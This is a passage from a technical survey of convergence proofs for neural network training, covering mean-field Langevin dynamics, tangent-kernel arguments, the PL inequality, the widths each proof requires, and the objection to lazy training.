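where μ also denotes the density. *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality for the mean-field Langevin dynamics with convex energy* (2024) uses this objective with a strongly convex V. The last term is the negative of the entropy, so it is large when neurons crowd together. It is convex in μ, so J is convex too.

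With noise, every stationary distribution minimizes J. The first variation of J is F′(μ) + V + τ log μ, up to a constant, and at a stationary distribution its gradient is zero wherever there are neurons. Noise spreads neurons over the whole space, so the gradient is zero everywhere and the first variation is constant. Because J is convex, no other probability distribution has a lower J. Chizat and Bach needed homogeneity and an initial distribution covering all directions to guarantee neurons in the useful ones, whereas here the noise keeps neurons in every direction.

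The rate comes from an analogue of the PL inequality. Let ν be the distribution with density proportional to

exp(−(F′(μ)(w) + V(w))/τ).

This is where the neurons would settle if the landscape stopped changing. Write KL(μ‖ν) for the relative entropy ∫ log(μ/ν) dμ, which is zero only if μ = ν. The log-Sobolev inequality with constant α > 0 requires

∫ ‖∇ log(μ/ν)‖² dμ ≥ 2α KL(μ‖ν).

*Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) interprets this as a Łojasiewicz inequality for the relative entropy in the Wasserstein geometry. If it holds with the same α throughout training, then

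dJ/dt = −τ² ∫ ‖∇ log(μ/ν)‖² dμ ≤ −2ατ² KL(μ‖ν).

Convexity of F supplies the other step. Replacing F by its tangent at μ gives a simpler objective that is never above J and equals it at μ. The minimum of the simpler objective is at ν, and its value there is exactly τ KL(μ‖ν) below J(μ). The lowest value J* of the true objective cannot be lower than that, so J(μ) − J* ≤ τ KL(μ‖ν). Combining the two steps,

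d(J − J*)/dt ≤ −2ατ(J − J*),

so the gap shrinks exponentially at a rate of at least 2ατ.

The size of α is the main cost. *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) obtains a log-Sobolev inequality for a squared penalty when the outputs of individual neurons and the derivative of the loss are both bounded. The penalty alone gives a good constant, and adding a function bounded by B to the exponent divides the constant by at most exp(4B). With V(w) = λ‖w‖² and |F′(μ)(w)| ≤ C, the guaranteed rate is

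2ατ = 4λ exp(−4C/τ).

For C = 1, the guaranteed convergence rate is about 0.07λ when τ = 1, but about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷λ when τ = 0.1. Weak noise keeps the objective close to the original loss, but the guaranteed rate is then too slow to be useful. A useful rate requires strong noise, which may move the objective far from the original loss. Actual convergence may be much faster than this bound.

Requiring bounded outputs also excludes neurons of the form vσ(u·x) with an unrestricted outgoing weight v. *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality* drops one of the usual assumptions and covers some ReLU networks in the mean-field limit.

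Convergence rates for training without noise are known in special cases. Petit and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhengdao Chen, Eric Vanden-Eijnden and Joan Bruna in which the training error of a wide network falls exponentially. The theorem requires fixed outgoing weights and linearly independent training inputs.

### Local rates for ReLU networks

For infinitely wide ReLU networks without noise, Chizat and colleagues prove convergence and a rate, provided training starts close to the target. The target is itself an infinitely wide ReLU network, the inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere in D dimensions, and the loss is the population loss.

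Because ReLU is homogeneous, a neuron's direction and its overall strength are all that matter. A density on the sphere of directions can therefore describe the network, and during training this density both moves around the sphere and grows or shrinks in place. The theorem assumes that the densities of the initial network and the target are positive everywhere and take equal values in opposite directions. If the initial density has γ square-integrable derivatives and the target density has γ + 1, with γ ≥ D/2, and if the initial loss is small enough, then the loss at time t is at most

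(1 + t/C)^(−(2γ + D + 2)/D)

times its initial value. D must be even, but only for convenience in the proof. The constant C and the allowed initial loss depend on the dimension, the smoothness and the smallest values of the densities.

The decay is polynomial because the ordinary PL inequality fails. In its place, the squared gradient is at least a constant times the loss raised to a power β greater than 1, which gives decay like t^(−1/(β−1)). The ordinary inequality fails because gradient flow corrects fine details of the density very slowly. In a simpler model on a torus with a uniform target, Chizat and colleagues calculate the speed for each frequency separately. For the model that corresponds to ReLU networks, doubling the frequency makes the error decay 2ᴰ times more slowly, or 16 times for D = 4. If both densities are smooth, the fine details start out small and contribute little to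 the loss. Most of the proof shows that the density stays smooth and positive during training.

The required smoothness grows with the dimension. With four inputs, two derivatives of the initial density are enough, and the loss falls like t^(−2.5). With 100 inputs, the theorem requires 50 derivatives for a decay of about t^(−2).

Positive densities also restrict which functions the network can represent. Under the symmetry assumption, it can represent smooth functions with f(x) = f(−x), but only after a large enough constant is added to them. Allowing negative outgoing weights would remove this restriction, but then many pairs of positive and negative densities represent the same function, and it is unclear which pair the flow should approach.

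A clean result may require starting close to the target, since finite ReLU networks can have strict bad local minima under the population loss. But in experiments with two inputs and 800 neurons in each network, Chizat and colleagues always observed convergence to the target, even from starting points that the theorem does not cover. The loss fell slightly faster than the theorem predicts.

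## How do proofs for very wide networks use convexity in the outputs?

In the mean-field limit, a network averages its m neurons, and each neuron can move far during training. Dividing the sum of the neurons by √m instead of m makes each contribution larger, so the outputs can reach their targets while every neuron hardly moves. The network then behaves almost like a model linear in its weights, for which the training loss is convex. Most convergence proofs for wide but finite networks apply in this setting, called the lazy regime. They give an exponential convergence rate and an explicit sufficient width, neither of which Chizat and Bach's mean-field theorem provides.

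### The tangent kernel

Write f for the list of outputs on the n training examples, y for the targets and e = f − y for the errors, and let the loss be L = ½‖e‖². As before, J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, so the gradient of L is Jᵀe. Gradient flow moves the weights according to dw/dt = −Jᵀe, and the chain rule gives

de/dt = J dw/dt = −Ke, where K = JJᵀ.

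The n × n matrix K is the tangent kernel. Its entry Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of the gradients of the outputs on examples i and j, so it measures how much correcting one example changes the output on the other. If the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above λ throughout training, then

d‖e‖²/dt = −2eᵀKe ≤ −2λ‖e‖²,

and hence ‖e(t)‖² ≤ exp(−2λt) ‖e(0)‖².

The equation de/dt = −Ke holds for any differentiable network, but K generally varies as the weights change. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the tangent kernel in 2018 and showed that it stays constant during training in the infinite-width limit. This reduces training to a linear differential equation (*Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows*, 2026).

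To see how the errors behave, consider a very wide ReLU network and two training examples. The network has one hidden layer, Gaussian incoming weights of variance one, and outgoing weights fixed at 1 or −1. Its kernel entry Kᵢⱼ is xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of neurons that are active on both examples. If the two inputs have length one and are 60 degrees apart, xᵢ·xⱼ is 1/2 and the fraction is 1/3, so the off-diagonal entries are 1/6. Half of the neurons are active on any single example, so the diagonal entries are 1/2. The kernel's eigenvalues are 2/3, for errors that are equal on both examples, and 1/3, for errors of equal size and opposite sign.

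Suppose the network starts with output 0 on both examples and the targets are 1 and 0. The errors then develop as follows:

| Time | Error on example 1 | Error on example 2 | Squared error ‖e‖² | Bound exp(−2t/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.252 | 0.116 | 0.077 | 0.135 |
| 6 | −0.077 | 0.059 | 0.0093 | 0.018 |
| 9 | −0.026 | 0.024 | 0.0012 | 0.0025 |

The second example starts with no error, but raising the first output also raises the second, so the second example's error rises to 1/8 before falling. The total error falls throughout. If the angle between the inputs is 6 degrees instead of 60, the smallest eigenvalue drops from 0.33 to about 0.02, and separating the two outputs takes about 17 times as long. If the inputs are identical, the eigenvalue is zero and no network can fit different targets to them.

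### How the proof closes

The bound on the errors assumes that λ stays positive, which depends on how far the weights move. The proof shows that when the errors decay fast, the weights stay near their start, so the kernel stays near its initial value and the decay stays fast. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) gives a general version of this argument. For squared error and gradient flow, the argument needs only three quantities: the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of K at the start, the initial error ‖e(0)‖, and a constant β such that moving the weights a distance r changes J by at most βr.

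**The kernel stays positive near the start.** The smallest singular value of J is √λ₀ at the start. It stays at or above √λ₀/2 within a distance √λ₀/(2β) of the starting point, so the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least λ₀/4 in that region.

**The path is short.** The weights move at speed ‖Jᵀe‖, which is at least (√λ₀/2)‖e‖ inside this ball. The error norm falls at the rate

−d‖e‖/dt = ‖Jᵀe‖²/‖e‖ ≥ (√λ₀/2) ‖Jᵀe‖.

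Every unit of distance therefore lowers ‖e‖ by at least √λ₀/2. Since ‖e‖ cannot fall below zero, the whole path inside the ball has length at most 2‖e(0)‖/√λ₀.

**The path never leaves the ball** if this length is less than the radius, which means that

4β‖e(0)‖ < λ₀.

The weights never leave the region where the kernel bound holds, because the errors limit their total movement to less than the distance needed to leave it. The squared error therefore falls at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t/2), and the weights converge to a global minimum with zero loss.

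Width matters because it makes β small. Divide the output by √m, fix the outgoing weights at 1 or −1, and use inputs of length one and an activation whose second derivative is at most c. Each neuron then contributes a change of order 1/√m to J, and adding up over neurons and examples gives β = c√(n/m). The kernel, by contrast, is an average over neurons, so λ₀ approaches a fixed number as the width grows. If the outputs start at zero and the targets are between −1 and 1, then ‖e(0)‖ is at most √n, and the condition holds when

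m > 16c²n²/λ₀².

With 100 examples, c = 1 and λ₀ = 0.1, this requires 16 million neurons. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) derives a similar condition with explicit constants for networks that learn to solve differential equations, and the required width also grows with the squared initial error. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) uses the same reasoning to prove exponential convergence for such transformers if a related kernel is positive at the start and the initial loss is small enough.

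ReLU needs a separate argument because its derivative jumps when a neuron switches on or off. If the data inputs have length one and no neuron's weights move further than r, only neurons whose weighted input starts within r of zero can switch. With Gaussian initial weights, the fraction of neurons that start this close is at most about 0.8r. Each neuron's weights move a distance proportional to 1/√m, so in a wide enough network only a small fraction of neurons switch and the kernel again changes little.

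### What the loss contributes and what the network contributes

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, and suppose the loss satisfies the PL inequality in the outputs with constant κ. If every eigenvalue of K is at least λ, then

½‖∇L‖² = ½gᵀKg ≥ λ · ½‖g‖² ≥ λκ(L − L*).

The loss determines κ, which is 1 for squared error because g = e. λ depends on the network, and width keeps it from falling. The convergence proof therefore uses convexity only to obtain the PL inequality, and Song and colleagues' theorem also covers non-convex losses that satisfy that inequality.

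Logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, does not satisfy the PL inequality for all outputs, and here convexity enters directly. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (2019), by Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer and trains the incoming weights. Because ReLU is homogeneous, the output on example i equals ∇f(xᵢ)·w. If we freeze these gradients at their current values, we get a linear model with the same loss and the same gradient at w, and its loss is convex in the weights. For any fixed reference weights w̄, convexity gives

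d(½‖w − w̄‖²)/dt = −∇L(w)·(w − w̄) ≤ −(L(w) − L̃(w̄)),

where L̃ is the frozen model's loss. So as long as L(w) exceeds L̃(w̄), the weights move closer to w̄. If L̃(w̄) stays below ε/4, the average loss up to time t is at most ε/4 + ‖w(0) − w̄‖²/(2t), which eventually drops below ε.

The network only has to be wide enough that the gradients stay close to their initial values and the same w̄ works throughout training. The necessary width is polylogarithmic in n and 1/ε if the initial gradients separate the two classes with a margin that does not shrink as n grows. Song and colleagues point out that this guarantee is weaker than convergence at an exponential rate, because it applies to an average over training.

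### Why local convexity is not available

In overparameterised networks, meaning here those with more parameters than training examples, there is typically no convex region around a global minimum. Proofs therefore usually can't use the more obvious strategy of showing that training enters such a region.

*The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2018) describes the set of global minima. Suppose a network has p parameters, one output and a smooth activation, and can fit n < p examples exactly. Each example imposes one equation on the weights, so the solutions form a smooth surface of dimension p − n, if necessary after an arbitrarily small change to the targets. With 10,000 parameters and 1,000 examples, the surface has 9,000 dimensions. At each point on the surface, the Hessian of the loss has n positive eigenvalues and p − n zero ones. For the loss ½‖e‖², this Hessian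 is JᵀJ, so its positive eigenvalues are the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel. They measure how steeply the loss rises away from the surface.

This surface is usually curved. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, note that the minima of a convex function on a ball form a convex set, and a curved surface is not a convex set. They prove that the squared error is not convex in any neighbourhood of a zero-loss point if J is nonzero there and the Hessian of at least one output has rank above 2n.

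The loss (ab − 1)²/2 is not convex near its minimum at (1, 1), but it satisfies the PL inequality there with a constant of about 2. The minima near (1, 1) lie on the hyperbola ab = 1, and the midpoint between two of them has ab > 1 and therefore a positive loss. The determinant of the Hessian is (1 − ab)(3ab − 1), which is negative when ab is slightly above 1, so there is negative curvature arbitrarily close to every global minimum.

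Liu and colleagues therefore replace local convexity with the PL inequality on a ball around the starting point. For squared error, they require

½‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μL(w)

for all w within a distance 2ℓ‖e(0)‖/μ of the start, where ℓ bounds the largest singular value of J. They prove that the ball then contains a solution with zero loss and that gradient descent with a small enough step size η reaches one, multiplying the loss by at most 1 − ημ at each step. The theorem does not assume in advance that a solution exists. What the loss looks like outside the ball is irrelevant, so there may be bad local minima there.

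The inequality follows if the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least μ on the ball. This condition requires p ≥ n, because K is an n × n matrix of rank at most p. Where K has a zero eigenvalue, the gradient vanishes at a positive loss for some choice of targets. Liu and colleagues expect the points where K has a zero eigenvalue to form a set of dimension n − 1, which is a small part of weight space when p is much larger than n.

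### How wide must the network be?

The first finite-width theorems required enormous networks. According to Song and colleagues, Simon Du, Xiyu Zhai and their coauthors proved in 2018 that gradient descent converges for ReLU networks with one hidden layer if the width is of order n⁶, where n is the number of training examples, and no two inputs are parallel. That year, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Yuanzhi Li and Zhao Song covered deep networks with a width of order n²⁴, which is 10⁷² for 1,000 examples. In *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, Zou and Gu (2019) reduced the required width by bounding the gradient from below more tightly and measuring the length of gradient descent's path more precisely.

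*Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019), by Samet Oymak and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi, trains only the incoming weights and needs about n² parameters for smooth activations. Song and colleagues train both layers and need about n^(3/2) parameters. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues point out that this figure assumes bounded outgoing weights and rises to n^(5/3) without that assumption. They also list results by Quynh Nguyen and Marco Mondelli and by Andrea Montanari and Yiqiao Zhong. The table omits logarithms and the dependence on depth and on how well separated the inputs are. The input dimension is d.

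| Result | Hidden layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Du, Zhai and coauthors | One | n⁶ |
| Allen-Zhu, Li and Song | Many | n²⁴ |
| Zou and Gu, gradient descent | Many | n⁸ |
| Zou and Gu, stochastic gradient descent | Many | n¹⁷ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | One, incoming weights only | n²/d |
| Song and colleagues | One | n^(5/3)/d |
| Nguyen and Mondelli | Many | n² in one layer |
| Montanari and Zhong | One | n/d |

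A network of width n/d has about n parameters, and any proof based on a positive kernel needs at least n. Montanari and Zhong therefore come within logarithmic factors of the minimum, but they assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere and that the output scale is large.

Eftekhari, Song and Cevher (2019), in *Nearly Minimal Over-Parametrization of Shallow Neural Networks*, claimed that a width proportional to n is enough for much more general data. They use smooth activations, assume that the outgoing weights stay bounded, and multiply each gradient step for the incoming weights by (XXᵀ)⁻¹, where the columns of X are the inputs. Their proof treats the numbers uⱼ·xᵢ, one for each neuron and example, as free variables, which is valid only if the inputs are linearly independent. The theorem is meant for n ≥ d, but the inputs cannot be linearly independent when there are more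 examples than input dimensions, so the proof does not establish the result in that case. The theorem's assumptions on the data even allow two identical inputs with different targets, which no network can fit.

### The objection to lazy training

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach trace this kind of convergence to the scale of the output, which need not have anything to do with width. The closing condition 4β‖e(0)‖ < λ₀ shows why. Multiply the output of any network by a number α, and suppose that it starts at zero. J is then multiplied by α, so β grows by a factor α and λ₀ by a factor α², while e(0) stays the same. The condition becomes

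4β‖e(0)‖ < αλ₀,

which holds for large enough α whenever the initial kernel is positive definite.

A network with only two weights, a and b, and output α(ab − 1) can also be lazy. If both weights start at 1 and the target is 1, training with α = 1 moves them to √2 ≈ 1.41 and doubles the kernel. With α = 100, they stop at about 1.005, and the kernel grows by only 1%. In a wide network, replacing the factor 1/m by 1/√m multiplies the output by √m, which has the same effect as increasing α.

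A lazy network fits the data by combining the features it had at the start, which are the derivatives of its output with respect to the weights at their random initial values. It is essentially a kernel method, and like the kernel methods that Bach compared with convex neural networks, it cannot concentrate its neurons on the few directions that matter for a problem. Eftekhari and colleagues report that networks trained in this regime often perform poorly on new data. The convergence proofs are still valid, but they may not describe the networks people use, which do learn features.

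One reply is that a convergence proof needs only a positive kernel, not a constant one. Song and colleagues' proof allows the smallest singular value of J to halve and the largest to grow by half, and they choose the initial weights to make lazy training less likely. Liu and colleagues note that applying a nonlinear function to the output generally makes the kernel of a wide network vary, but the PL inequality still holds if that function's slope is bounded away from zero. In both cases, however, the weights remain in a ball around their initial values.

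### Proofs that let the weights leave their start

In *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) prove convergence with only about log n neurons, at any scale of the initial weights, if the inputs are nearly orthogonal. They train both layers of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and assume that each neuron's outgoing weight v starts at least as large, in absolute value, as the length of its incoming weight vector u. Gradient flow conserves v² − ‖u‖², so v never changes sign.

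For exactly orthogonal inputs, the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the incoming weights is diagonal. Each example's entry is proportional to the sum of the squared outgoing weights of the neurons active on that example, so the kernel stays positive as long as every example has an active neuron. Dana and colleagues show that if some neuron is active on an example at the start and its outgoing weight has the same sign as the target, then at least one such neuron remains active on that example throughout training. A random neuron meets both conditions with probability 1/4, so with m neurons and n examples, the probability that some example has no such neuron at the start is at most n(3/4)ᵐ. Their theorem requires 4 log(n/δ) neurons, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, that is 47 neurons.

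The drawback is that, for random inputs, the dimension d must be at least a constant times n², or on the order of a million for 1,000 examples. Dana and colleagues give an example in which training fails without the assumption on the initial weights, and the default initialisation in PyTorch, a common software library, is very unlikely to satisfy that assumption.

Tsipory and colleagues control the kernel by adding Gaussian noise of variance 2τ per unit of time to gradient flow. They also add weight decay, chosen so that noise and decay alone would preserve the initial Gaussian distribution of the weights. Only the loss then changes this distribution. The weights can move far, but events that were extremely unlikely at the start remain unlikely. If the kernel is badly conditioned at the start with probability P, the probability that it is badly conditioned at any later time is at most about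 P^(cτ) for a constant c.

For inputs that are well separated, P is about exp(−m/n), up to constants and logarithms, so the width must exceed n/τ. The noise also prevents the loss from reaching zero. With one hidden layer and the usual scaling of the weights, the expected loss falls exponentially to a floor proportional to nτ, at a rate that does not depend on τ. A low floor requires τ to be well below 1/n, so the width must be of order n². Deep networks need a width of order n³. For one hidden layer, switching off the noise after a while lets the loss converge to zero with high probability, under further conditions on the dimension. The theorem requires activations to be smooth, and also bounded in the last hidden layer, which excludes ReLU.

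These widths are no smaller than those in the best noiseless proofs, but the weights no longer have to stay near their starting values. In Tsipory and colleagues' experiments with a shallow network, the direction of J changed substantially when they added noise. Random noise moves the weights anyway, so this change is not evidence that the network learns useful features. The proof also fails when the output is scaled down as in the mean-field limit, where neurons do move towards useful directions. With this scaling, the floor is low only if 1/τ is at least of order nm, but the width must exceed n/τ, and no width satisfies both conditions.

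*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proves that gradient descent converges to the neighbourhood of a critical point. The proof avoids the lazy regime without adding noise and requires only one wide block near the output. The paper also proves separately that all critical points outside an exceptional set are global minima, but gradient descent may still end near that set.
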